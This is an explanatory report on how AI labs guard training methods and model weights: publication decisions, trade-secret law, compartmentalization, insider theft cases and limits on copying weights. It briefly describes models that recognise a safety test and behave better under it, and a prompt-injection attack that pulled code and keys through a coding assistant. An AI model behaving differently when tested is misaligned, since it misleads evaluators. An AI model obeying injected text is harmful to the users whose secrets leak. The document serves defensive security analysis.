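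It is much less clear that the rules drove people away. Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks technical staff, found that DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures fell from about 12 to 1 in mid-2023 to about 2 to 1 in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, told Nolan that the decline "coincided" with the tighter rules, and the firm's researchers think the rules may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions. That is a correlation, and two ratios three years apart don't show whether the decline began before the rules did.

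Current and former DeepMind staff mostly gave other reasons for the departures. Five of them told Nolan about cash-heavy offers from rivals, frustration at Google's place in the race, sinking morale, and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies go public. A former engineer complained that people who had joined a research lab suddenly had to build products, which concerns the work more than publishing. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026), Nolan had already blamed those three problems for the lab's troubles. People leaving DeepMind most often went to Anthropic, which doesn't publish how it trains its best models either, so it would be an odd choice for anyone who left mainly to publish training methods.

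### A decision procedure for one finding

A fixed embargo treats a trivial finding and a valuable one alike. A lab would do better to ask five questions about each finding:

1. Could publication enable serious harm?
2. Can outsiders infer the finding from the product?
3. Would rivals soon find it anyway?
4. Would it help defenders or safety research?
5. What does silence cost the authors?

The first consideration is serious harm, because it can be reason enough to withhold a result. In some fields, a lab may not want to pursue the research at all, which is a stronger measure than withholding a paper. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told researchers to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions might break cryptography, according to The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*.

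Observation and rediscovery limit how long a secret can last. Suppose rivals will find a method on their own in *t*₁ months, will be able to infer it from the product in *t*₂ months, and will have something better in *t*₃ months. The lead that remains is

*L* = min(*t*₁, *t*₂, *t*₃)

If the lab's lead would last *L* months and is worth *v* a month, secrecy is worth at most *v* × *L*. Withholding the finding also does harm each month, including to defenders who could have used it and to the researchers' careers. The lab should keep it secret only while *v* is larger than that monthly harm. Nobody can measure these quantities well, but estimating them at least gives the lab a date on which to publish. It also exposes a conflict of interest, because the lab gets all of *v* while outsiders may suffer most of the harm. The commercial side of the company therefore shouldn't make the decision alone.

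The two invented cases below lead to opposite decisions about publication. Larch, the method from the registry, reorders training data and saves 10% of the computing power. Alder is a discovery that models can recognise a widely used safety test and behave better while taking it. The Alder team has also found a change to the test that fixes the problem.

| Question | Larch | Alder |
|---|---|---|
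| Serious harm? | Little, beyond making training cheaper for everyone | Some; a careless developer could exploit the flaw until testers fix it |
| Can outsiders infer it? | Probably not | Yes, by studying the test, which is public |
| Would rivals find it? | In about nine months | Probably within months |
| Help for safety research? | Almost none | A lot, since other labs rely on the test |
| Cost to the authors? | A good paper, delayed | A good paper, and the discomfort of knowing about a flaw that others don't |
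| Decision | Withhold, with a review every quarter | Warn other labs at once; publish within about a month |

A rival planning a $200 million training run would save about $20 million if it knew about Larch. TSMC's approach of publishing the gain without the recipe wouldn't protect Larch, because a paper announcing that a different data order saves 10% would give away most of the secret, and a competent team could find the settings by experiment. The lab should therefore say nothing about Larch until a rival publishes the idea or the lab stops using it. In the meantime, the authors should get an internal award and a date for the next review.

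The Alder finding would embarrass the lab if the lab had used the flawed test on its own released model. Embarrassment is deliberately left out of the five questions. DeepMind's scientists reported that papers exposing product weaknesses had become harder to publish, and a paper on a finding like Alder would be one of those.

This procedure takes a few hours of senior people's time for each finding. It is most likely to fail through repeated delay, because reviewers who are unsure will choose to wait, then wait again at the next review. A lab can counter this by publishing by default when a deadline passes, unless an executive signs for an extension. Reviewers can also approve several individually harmless papers that together reveal something important, much as SemiAnalysis could compare TSMC's figures with its supplier's. Someone should check each draft against what the lab and its partners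 have already published.

### What openness is worth

Publication speeds up the whole field, including the lab that publishes. A crude model shows why labs withhold their findings anyway. Suppose five equally good labs each find *k* useful improvements a year, with no overlap. Each lab can use 5*k* improvements if they all publish, but only *k* if none do. If just one lab withholds, it still has 5*k* while the others have 4*k*. Each lab therefore gains a lead by withholding, but if they all do it, they lose most of the progress they could have shared. In practice labs rediscover each other's ideas, which makes the loss smaller than the model suggests but also means they duplicate a lot of work.

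Withholding research most affects the outsiders who depend on it. The chief executive of Iris.ai, a small European AI startup, warned that DeepMind's restrictions on publishing would stifle innovation, according to The Next Web. Iris.ai has an interest in opposing the restrictions because it gets research free from Google, but the warning may still be right.

Openness also lets other people find mistakes. Jones could compare TSMC's graph with its announced figures only because TSMC had shown the graph. In a closed lab, the people who check a method usually want it to work and may have no way of trying it on anyone else's models.

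Open-weight developers, who release their weights for anyone to download, limit what secrecy can achieve. In January 2025 DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. DeepSeek also published a paper explaining how it had trained the model by rewarding correct answers and describing approaches that had failed. OpenAI had been selling a reasoning model for months without explaining its training in comparable detail. Any lab that was guarding a similar method lost the secret when DeepSeek published. So a lab estimating how soon rivals would find something should consider its most open rival as well as its most capable one.

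### Safety data from Samsung's chip plants

Secrecy can also keep information from people who need it for reasons unrelated to competition, as happened in the chip industry. Hwang Yu-mi went to work at a Samsung chip factory in her last year of high school, bathing silicon wafers in chemicals. She died of leukaemia four years later, in 2007, aged 22. Her father, a taxi driver named Hwang Sang-gi, learned that a 30-year-old worker on the same line had died of the same disease. The government rejected his first claim for compensation. Claims Journal's *Trade Secret Protection Blocks Sick Samsung Workers From Data* (2016) reports that he sued and then struggled to get details about conditions in the factory.

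Those details could decide a case. A court linked two Samsung workers' deaths to their jobs in 2011, and a Seoul court reached a similar conclusion about another worker in 2013. According to Claims Journal (2013), the judges in the later case noted that existing studies had not covered exposure during maintenance, blackouts and gas leaks, when toxic gas levels can rise sharply. A family can't reconstruct events like these without the company's records.

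In 2018 Banolim, a group that campaigns for semiconductor workers' health, asked the labour authorities for reports from 1994 to 2015 on the working environment at Samsung's Giheung plant and others. The labour ministry agreed to release them, but Samsung objected that they contained trade secrets, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Supreme Court Partially Rules in Favor of Banollim's Lawsuit*. In April 2018 a committee of semiconductor experts at the industry ministry sided with Samsung. It said a reader could infer national core technology from the reports because they named processes and gave the chemicals and quantities used. The Asia Business Daily reports that an appeals commission partly accepted Samsung's claims in July, and a court in Suwon later ruled partly in its favour too. Banolim also challenged the commission's decision in court and won in part, and the Supreme Court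 upheld that result in April 2021.

The industry ministry's committee was probably right that the reports could help a competitor. Chemicals and quantities are part of a process recipe, but a doctor also needs to know which chemicals a sick patient worked with and in what quantities. The same page can be both a trade secret and essential safety evidence, so proving that it is a trade secret doesn't settle whether the company may withhold it.

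South Korean law leans towards secrecy. Its industrial technology act has an article titled "Non-Disclosure of Information on National Core Technology", according to the Korea Legislation Research Institute. In a translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the act's definition covers designated information needed to develop, produce or use a product. That is broad enough to include a good deal of safety data. Campaigners complained, in a text published by Open Net Korea, that parliament had widened the non-disclosure rules when it should have fixed them, and said they planned a constitutional challenge.

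A middle option would be to show the full reports to the workers' doctors and lawyers, and to judges, under a confidentiality order. Taiwan's courts already use such orders to protect TSMC's secrets during trials. This would help a family with a claim, but it wouldn't tell future workers what they were breathing.

### Redactions in AI transparency laws

AI law has a similar problem. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) examined draft bills in New York, California, Michigan and Illinois that would require frontier developers to publish safety and security protocols, which explain how a company tests for and manages catastrophic risks. All four bills let a developer redact whatever it considered necessary to protect its trade secrets, and none had a process for contesting a redaction.

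Hattingh says a developer might, in good faith, redact something the public needs, such as a new testing procedure that rivals could copy if they knew its basic premise. Hattingh's other concern is that a developer might redact an embarrassing passage because it is arguably a trade secret. The legal definition of a trade secret is wide enough to include knowledge of what doesn't work, and even the fact that a company is pursuing a particular capability.

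The drafts required developers to describe and justify their redactions as far as they could without revealing the secret. Every draft except California's let the state's attorney general ask for the full text. The Illinois and Michigan drafts also required a yearly audit, although Hattingh doubts that auditors chosen by the developer would have the expertise or interest to judge trade-secret claims. California's final act, signed in September 2025, kept the exemption and required developers to retain the unredacted information for five years.

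Hattingh proposes two changes. The first is a public-interest exception that would stop developers from using trade secrecy to withhold information the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk. Under the second, a developer would submit its redactions to the attorney general, who could challenge them after hearing the developer's case and considering other ways to disclose the information. US rules on hazardous chemicals and several states' rules on fracking already allow challenges of this kind. Kilic (2024), in *Into Uncharted Waters*, also argues for public-interest exceptions, on the grounds that trade-secret protection is now easy for companies to claim and hard for outsiders to dispute.

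These changes would probably help, but developers would still have a lot of freedom over what to put in a protocol. A company that feared forced disclosure could write a vaguer one, a weakness Hattingh partly concedes. The unredacted copies would also need protection, since a state attorney general's office may be much easier to break into than a frontier lab.

The US Constitution gives lawmakers a reason to act early. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court recognised trade secrets as property, which the government may not take without compensation. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency safety data on its pesticides. Disclosing the data could be a taking if Monsanto had supplied it while the law guaranteed secrecy, but not if the law already allowed disclosure by then. The test is whether the company had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" of secrecy.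 In 2002 an appeals court found that Philip Morris had such an expectation about its cigarette ingredients simply because American law had traditionally let tobacco companies keep them secret. Hattingh worries that unconditional exemptions now will give AI companies the same argument later.

### Outside evaluators and the companies' reply

Labs have also tried to control what outside evaluators publish. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) said both companies had privately sought significant control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would take secrets to rivals. Proposals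 included having lab employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. Another person told Reuters that information relevant to a model's risk can overlap with what labs consider crucial intellectual property, which leads to arguments and redactions.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. According to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, OpenAI usually removes confidential details, and evaluators may say when it has made large cuts. Stan adds that both labs wanted strict control until at least 5 October, and that Anthropic's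 talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

OpenAI's rule is better than silent redaction because readers know that something is missing. They still can't tell whether the missing paragraph described a training method or an alarming result. A neutral reviewer chosen by neither the lab nor the evaluator could settle that by reading the full report. The ban on working at two labs at once is more reasonable as a precaution against leaks, but it would create a shortage if few people are qualified to do the work.

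### Staff who speak out

If a lab redacts too much, its own employees may be the only people who know. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act gives them some protection, granting immunity to people who confidentially report illegal activity to the authorities or disclose a secret in a sealed court filing. The European Union's trade-secret directive has exceptions for whistleblowing and for protecting legitimate interests. Kilic considers the American safeguards far from comprehensive. The federal immunity doesn't cover employees who tell a journalist, or who report a dangerous model when no one has broken the law. California's 2025 act goes further for frontier labs by protecting certain employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities.

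Contracts can discourage people from speaking out even where the law would protect them. In November 2026 DeepMind staff in London protested against non-disparagement clauses, which forbid criticism of the company. Many had signed them as a condition of employment. Dozens joined an internal discussion, and according to Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, one said that even if the clause were unenforceable, "the reason is to basically intimidate people". Google replied that it doesn't apply the restriction to former employees and has changed the contracts of new hires, but researchers want it to amend the old contracts too, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, credits Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, with helping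 to force the change for former staff.

A ban on criticism doesn't protect a trade secret. An employee can call a product unsafe without revealing how the company trained it, and a confidentiality agreement already covers the training methods. A lab's secrecy contracts should omit non-disparagement clauses and name the authorities an employee may go to. American employers also have a financial reason to mention the federal immunity, because if they leave it out of an employee's confidentiality agreement, they can't recover exemplary damages or legal fees from that employee under the federal act.

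## Limiting who can see training methods

A lab that keeps a training method secret must also decide which of its employees may read it. At TSMC, senior managers handle such questions along with the IT department. TSMC's *Information Security* describes a committee for "proprietary information protection", the company's term for guarding trade secrets and other undisclosed information. The chief information security officer chairs it, and its members include the vice presidents for legal affairs, human resources, research and operations. The committee reviews the rules every quarter.

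TSMC also lists taking inventory of its information and controlling access to it among its yearly priorities, and it tests employees' awareness of security threats. According to TSMC's account of its 2017 programme, new employees take a basic course on protecting secrets on their first day, and later take online courses suited to their jobs, with a refresher every year. That year the company also made 24 posters and eight short films on the subject. In response, 93% of employees agreed that the campaign had deepened their awareness, though this is weak evidence that anyone became more careful. TSMC's *Proprietary Information Protection* adds that the company tightened its control of suppliers' badges and access to information in the same year.

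None of these documents gives TSMC's rules on phones, storage devices or printing. The best public evidence that a chipmaker watches for copying comes from the Samsung case, which is also evidence that such controls can do little.

### What device controls miss

The prosecutors' account suggests that the Samsung researcher copied the recipe by hand to escape notice. If so, Samsung's controls on files and cameras worked as intended, but the recipe still reached CXMT. Few guards would question a company notebook, and one who opened it would have had to recognise twelve pages of stolen settings among ordinary working notes.

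Samsung might have had a better chance of catching the copying while it was happening, since it took several days. Someone who opens hundreds of steps in order, many of them outside their own work, may leave a trail in the access logs even without saving a file, so a lab should log what people open as well as what they copy. This wouldn't help much with a short training method, which an employee can read once for a legitimate reason and remember.

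Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information from Google's network to a personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the material to his own computer. By then he had discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese startup and had begun founding another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

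The stolen material covered the infrastructure for training models: Google's custom AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. That is a wide range for one engineer to have access to, and compartmentalizing access would probably have reduced what he could take. Ding's lawyers said he had copied personal notes to help him remember his work. According to The Wire China, prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the secrets to anybody.

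On 29 January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). In August, Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions but overturned the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding had intended or known that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

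In September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison minus one day, followed by two years of supervised release. Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. He is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

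Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That ought to worry labs more than a brilliant theft would, because Ding kept moving files out for about eleven months. Uploads to a Google Cloud account may also have looked normal on Google's own network. Any lab whose parent company sells cloud storage needs to be able to tell an employee's personal account from its own systems.

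A thief may record conversations instead of taking documents. In October 2026 an OpenAI engineer was arrested and charged with hiding a recording device in a conference room. Officials described this as an effort to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Executives used the room, and the engineer must stay in custody after prosecutors cited "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia", according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*. The allegation is unproven. RAND's level 4 includes sensors for covert radios, but a recorder that only stores sound may give off no signal for them to detect, so searching the room would be more reliable.

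Device controls work best against bulk copying. For a method that someone can remember or overhear, it matters more how many people know it in the first place. Suppose each of *n* people who know a method has the same independent chance *p* of leaking it in a year. The chance of at least one leak is then

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p*, each person's chance of leaking a method, is 0.5%, the chance of at least one leak is about 63% when 200 people know the method. It is about 7% for Larch, the invented data-ordering method from the registry, which 14 people know. The 0.5% is only a guess, and the calculation assumes that leaks are independent. They wouldn't be, because a spy would choose whom to approach, but a shorter list still gives the spy fewer people to choose from.

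### Compartments from level 2 to level 5

A compartment is a body of information open only to a named list of people and systems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartmentalization as the central principle for protecting training methods. The compartments they propose get stricter at each security level from level 2 up, and each level keeps the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Limits on people | Limits on devices and places | What a research team loses |
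|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Teams see only the methods they need; managers decide | Encrypted, centrally managed devices; no secrets by text or personal email | The freedom to browse other teams' work |
| 3 | Software enforces a named list for each compartment; screening of new staff; alerts about unusual behaviour | No personal devices for research; almost no USB sticks; limits on printing, screenshots and copy-and-paste | Convenience, and the time it takes to write and approve summaries |
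| 4 | Two people needed to open the most sensitive methods; approval for foreign travel; disclosure of relationships that could expose someone to pressure | Isolated networks; no Wi-Fi or outside devices in secure areas; searches on leaving | Online tools, easy travel and some privacy |
| 5 | Government clearance or an equivalent check; one top compartment per person | No remote work; possibly living quarters on site | Colleagues who can't get clearance, and people who know several top compartments |

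The RAND study illustrates the costs by following one request through every security level, though it doesn't estimate them in hours or dollars. Dr. Chen, an imaginary researcher who works on training data, wants to know how another team's training recipe depends on the mix of data. In a company with almost no security, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen saves it on her laptop.

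At level 2, Chen asks her manager, who asks the head of the other team. The head then sends a summary of the part Chen needs. The arrangement depends on managers' discipline. It is inexpensive, but an answer that used to take minutes might now take a day. An attacker who breaks into Chen's account gets her team's material and the summary, but not the recipe.

At level 3, the company gives each compartment a meaningless codename. Someone cleared for the recipe writes a summary that leaves out the techniques and settings, and sends it through a channel that logs every transfer. Monitoring software raises an alert because nothing has passed between the sender's and recipient's compartments before. Level 3 also requires an insider-threat programme, in which software flags changes in how each person normally works, such as a sudden rise in the number of files they open, and security staff randomly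 check desks and devices. By level 3, the lab needs people to read the alerts, and researchers will notice the delays.

At level 4, two people must approve the summary, which carries a hidden mark identifying the recipient. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an attacker who controls every server in Chen's compartment still can't decrypt the recipe. Under RAND's benchmark, the security team also looks for warning signs in building-entry logs, travel and the content of messages. Reading employees' messages may discourage them from reporting dangers, even though RAND calls for whistleblower protection from level 2 upwards.

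At level 5, Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through administrators who aren't allowed to see technical content. Two researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and two people hand it over on removable media. The benchmark would limit access to staff cleared by a single country, which could exclude many of a lab's foreign researchers. Secure buildings and clearances can also take years to arrange, so a lab that expects to need this level has to start well in advance.

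RAND's experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 and about the need for compartments. They disagreed about the more disruptive measures, though both sides generally accepted that strong security was expensive and that the need for it was real. A panel can't settle in general whether the benefits justify the expense, since that depends on what the method is worth and who wants it. A lab can at least avoid putting everyone under the strictest rules by applying level 4 to a few methods and level 2 to the rest.

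The experts also disagree about soundproofed and shielded rooms. If the charge against the OpenAI engineer is true, it supports the intelligence specialists' worry about what people say in meetings, but soundproofing wouldn't stop a recorder inside the room.

### Why the fit is partial

A process recipe with hundreds of steps is fairly easy to divide. An engineer who works on etching (removing material from the silicon) can often do the job without knowing the settings for every other step, and a thief with a tenth of the recipe can't make the chip. Samsung evidently let some people see much more than a tenth, probably because somebody has to make the steps work together.

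A lab often can't split a training method among researchers, because the method may be a single idea. But it can limit how many people know each method and how many methods each person knows. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company limited how many people knew about any one technique for making training more efficient, so that many employees could leak one but very few could leak them all.

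OpenAI has used a similar arrangement for whole projects. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that staff developing o1, the company's first reasoning model, had to check that colleagues belonged to the project's "tent" before discussing it in shared offices. Labs have said much less about the drawbacks of such rules. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge, without survey data, that many developers probably have most of the level 1 and 2 measures already.

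Limiting access is likely to do more harm in AI than in chipmaking, because AI researchers often need to combine findings from several teams. A new way of filtering data can change which training settings work best, and a new architecture can make an old data technique useless. Someone who asks for a summary also has to know what to ask. Whoever writes Chen's summary will answer her question about the data mix, but may leave out an odd result that she would have recognised as important. Neither of them will know this happened, so the loss will go unrecorded. The RAND study describes the level 5 ban on working in several top compartments as particularly challenging for AI research.

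### AI agents need the same limits

AI coding and research agents can undo these arrangements without anyone intending it. An agent can often fix a bug or plan an experiment better if it can read the whole codebase, so engineers have good reason to give it wide access. It then has broader permissions than any of the people using it. Chen could ask the agent why training runs had become cheaper, and its answer might include the training recipe.

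Outsiders can exploit the same access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that in 2025 security researchers showed that attackers could extract source code and access keys from private repositories through GitHub's Copilot Chat, a coding assistant. The attack used prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into text that a model reads. An agent confined to one compartment could still be tricked this way, but it would have less information to leak.

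A sensible rule is that an agent may read only what its user may read and the task requires:

agent's access = user's access ∩ task's access

If Chen belongs to two compartments and asks for help with code in one, the agent should be able to read only that compartment. The system has to check permissions before the text reaches the model, since withholding a secret from the model protects it much better than telling the model not to reveal it.

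Checks on file access work when an agent looks up files as it needs them, but they can't stop a model trained on the entire codebase from repeating what it has learned. To prevent that, the lab would have to keep its secret methods out of the training data or train a separate model for each compartment, which costs more and probably gives worse help.

Agents also keep notes and send one another messages. An agent that works on Larch in the morning and on an open project in the afternoon should start the second task without its notes from the first. Messages between agents in different compartments should go through the same logged channel as Chen's summary, and a person should approve each one. These rules will annoy researchers who use agents to save time.

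Monitoring needs to change too, because software that looks for unusual behaviour would flag a person who opened 5,000 files in an hour, but that may be normal for a coding agent. Attempts to cross a compartment boundary are a better signal, because an agent with the right permissions should rarely make one. At level 4, RAND's benchmark bans coding assistants that send data to an outside company. Frontier labs can comply more easily than most companies because they have their own models, but a model running in-house can still expose one team's secrets to another.

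*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, ranks permission rules for agents third among the ten most important priorities. One author co-founded a company that makes tools for overseeing agents, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses and that independent reviewers considered. The ranking is evidence that people in the field consider the problem urgent, but not that anyone has a proven solution.

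### Dividing a group of 200

Suppose a lab wants to bring a 200-person research group, in which everyone can read everything, up to level 3. It creates five compartments for the 180 researchers. The other 20 people are infrastructure engineers, who keep the computers running and don't normally need to read the methods.

| Team | People | Can still read | Loses access to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 30 | Model designs and test results | Rules for choosing data; methods for improving trained models |
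| Training data | 40 | Data sources, filters and most data methods | Unreleased model designs; training settings |
| Training process | 40 | Training settings and fixes for failed runs | How the data team selects and orders documents |
| Post-training | 45 | Methods for improving a trained model | How colleagues built the model they receive |
| Running models | 25 | The finished design and methods for running it cheaply | Experimental designs; all training methods |
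| Infrastructure | 20 | System logs and computer usage | The content of all five compartments |

The twelve senior researchers who plan the main training runs keep access to all five compartments. Another 15 people have temporary access to a second compartment. Only the 14 people named for Larch can read it, whichever compartments their colleagues belong to. Infrastructure engineers can get access for a few hours to fix a fault, with the reason recorded.

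Before the change, 200 people could read five bodies of work, which makes 1,000 permissions. Afterwards there are 180 for the researchers' own compartments, 48 extra for the twelve planners and 15 temporary ones:

180 + (12 × 4) + 15 = 243

An attacker who takes over a random account now gets into about 1.2 compartments on average, instead of five. But a competent attacker will target the twelve planners, who are now the obvious people to bribe, recruit or impersonate, so the insider-threat team should give them most of its attention. At level 5, no single person could work in several of the most sensitive compartments, so if all five were classed as most sensitive, no one could plan a whole training run.

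The post-training team probably suffers most. Suppose its model starts ending answers abruptly because of the way Larch reorders the training data. The team could spend two weeks adjusting its own methods before anyone thought to ask the data team, and only the 14 people who know Larch would recognise the problem. The lab can reduce this risk by letting every team report symptoms to all the others, since describing a fault reveals much less than describing the method that caused it.

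Limiting access also takes ongoing staff time. If each of the 180 researchers asks one question a week that crosses a boundary, and each answer takes an hour to write and approve, the group spends 180 hours a week on summaries. That is full-time work for four or five people, not counting the time others spend waiting.

The division is too loose if the twelve planners become forty, if temporary access never expires, or if approvers haven't refused a request in months. Other signs of looseness are summaries that include exact settings and agent logs that contain files from compartments unrelated to the task. The division is too tight if two teams unknowingly run the same experiment, requests wait more than a week, or a run fails for a reason another team already knew.

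A private chat group where researchers swap results across compartments is a leak, but it often means that the official channel is too slow. Before tightening the rules, the lab should find out what the members were trying to learn. If most of the traffic is between the architecture and training-process teams, and approvers nearly always say yes to their requests, it would be better to merge those two compartments. That would add at most 70 permissions, leaving the total at less than a third of the original 1,000.

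## Protecting weights that can be copied whole

Compartments limit who can read a training method, but hardly anyone needs to read a weights file, so the main danger is that a thief copies it once. Semiconductor practice helps least with weights, because a lab has no time to respond after losing them, whereas a chipmaker that loses a process recipe usually does.

A chipmaker that obtains a rival's recipe still has to buy the machines, find materials that are pure enough and adjust hundreds of settings for its own equipment. If this takes 18 months and the recipe's owner discovers the theft after six, there is a year left for the owner to seek a court order and for governments to block exports of the machines before the chipmaker can sell chips made with the recipe.

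A thief can run a stolen model as soon as they have a large enough computer. A one-terabyte model would barely fit on a server with eight AI chips, each with 141 gigabytes of memory, and Nvidia has sold chips with that much memory since 2024. Serving millions of customers would take thousands of such servers, but an intelligence agency or a criminal group may want the model only for its own use.

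The owner also can't get the file back. A court can order a defendant to delete it, but can't tell how many copies the defendant has already sent abroad. The five-year sentence in the Samsung case and Linwei Ding's sentence of a year less a day may discourage other employees, but they would not remove a file from a foreign server, and foreign intelligence officers rarely stand trial. A lab should therefore put more effort into preventing the theft of weights than into collecting evidence for a lawsuit.

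### How fast the file can leave

The size of the file gives the lab one advantage. Take Rowan, an invented model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), each stored in one byte. The file is one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and the time needed to send it is

time = size in bits / bits per second

At 1 gigabit per second, a speed many home connections reach, copying Rowan takes about 2.2 hours. At 1 megabit per second it takes about 93 days, which gives the security team that long to notice. Limiting outgoing data does not protect training methods, because a page of text describing Larch would take only a few hundredths of a second to send at the slower speed.

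The 93-day figure is an upper estimate. Developers often shrink a model by storing each parameter in half a byte, which makes it cheaper to run but slightly worse, and a thief could copy that version in only 46 days. A network limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a storage drive, so RAND's third security level adds routine searches of the premises for unauthorised devices, and its fourth bans devices near the machines that store the weights.

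One megabit per second is a reasonable limit for a vault holding a model that nobody is using, but it is far too low for a public service. If a million people are reading Rowan's answers at once, and each receives 50 tokens a second at about four bytes a token, the service sends out 1.6 gigabits of text per second. The total limit has to be at least that high, and a thief who could use 1% of it would need less than six days to copy the weights. Demand also varies through the day, so a small amount of extra traffic is hard to spot. The lab therefore has to check what kind of data leaves each machine as well as how much.

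The experts RAND consulted in 2024 disagreed strongly about such limits. Some considered them an extremely useful defence that would hardly affect legitimate use, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to it. Who is right probably depends partly on which machines they had in mind. Even if a model is kept in a vault, the lab will sometimes need to move it to a new data centre within hours, so it needs a procedure for lifting the limit, which a thief will try to use.

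### Guarding the file

RAND's 2024 study recommends these main measures for protecting a lab's weights, based on existing security practice and expert advice:

| Measure | How it works | RAND level where it starts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few copies, in central storage | Every copy sits on a small number of monitored systems | 2 | Someone forgets an old copy |
| Few authorised people | Everyone else uses software that returns answers but can't return the file | 3 | An administrator can change the software |
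| Approval by two people | Nobody can open or move the weights alone | 3 | The second person approves without reading |
| Limits on outgoing data | Hardware caps the speed at which data can leave | 4 | Staff leave an exception in place |
| Encryption in use | The processor decrypts the weights only inside a protected area | 4 | The hardware has a flaw |
| Outside testing | Specialists try to steal the weights | 2, with much tougher tests at 3 and 4 | The lab puts some routes off limits |

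Central storage comes first because the other measures depend on it. A lab can guard its main copy closely and still have the model stolen through a less protected copy. Training software creates such copies when it saves the weights at intervals so that a run can resume after a crash. Engineers later make smaller or specialised versions, many of them nearly as valuable as the released model. Copies on a cloud provider's machines need the same protection, and the lab has to require it by contract.

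RAND's experts also disagreed about how many people should have access. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, and others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Requiring two people's approval makes the exact number less important. Suppose 30 people have access, and each has the 0.5% chance of turning thief in a given year that the earlier example used for leaking a method. If any of them can act alone, the chance of at least one theft is about 14%. If two have to act together, at least two of the 30 must be willing, and the chance falls to about 1%:

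1 − 0.995³⁰ − 30 × 0.005 × 0.995²⁹ ≈ 0.01

The true figure for insiders might be even lower, because the two would have to find each other. But an outsider who takes over two accounts doesn't need a willing insider, and a recruiter can choose two insiders who are already friends.

A lab can encrypt a model's weights on disk and while they travel between machines, but a normal computer has to decrypt them in memory to run the model, and anyone who controls that computer can then read them. With confidential computing, also called encryption in use, the processor keeps the decrypted weights in an area that even the machine's administrator can't read. The lab's key server releases the key only after the processor sends proof of which program it is running.

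RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was the next strategic step, although the technology wasn't ready for routine use in mid-2024. Two years later, the experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted still listed it as something to build, and ranked it fourth among the most important priorities in AI security. Their list also included a related idea, ranked eighth, for a tamper-resistant hardware module that would hold the weights and protect them from theft.

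Because any one of these measures can fail, RAND asks for two independent layers of security at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. If each layer independently stopped nine attacks in ten, two would let through one in a hundred and four would let through one in ten thousand. Layers are seldom that independent in practice. If the same administrator account can switch off all four, an attacker who takes over that account can bypass them all.

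The costs rise in the same way, and level 4 may mean changing how the lab sets up its data centres. RAND's experts disagreed deeply about what the highest levels require. At the extremes, some thought level 3 would be enough against every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

### What labs claim

Labs have published commitments that cover some of these measures. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and preliminary limits on outgoing data. It designed them mainly to stop criminals and other non-state attackers, and excluded from their scope state programmes that specifically target the company. These protections are closest to RAND's level 3, though Anthropic didn't claim to meet the whole benchmark.

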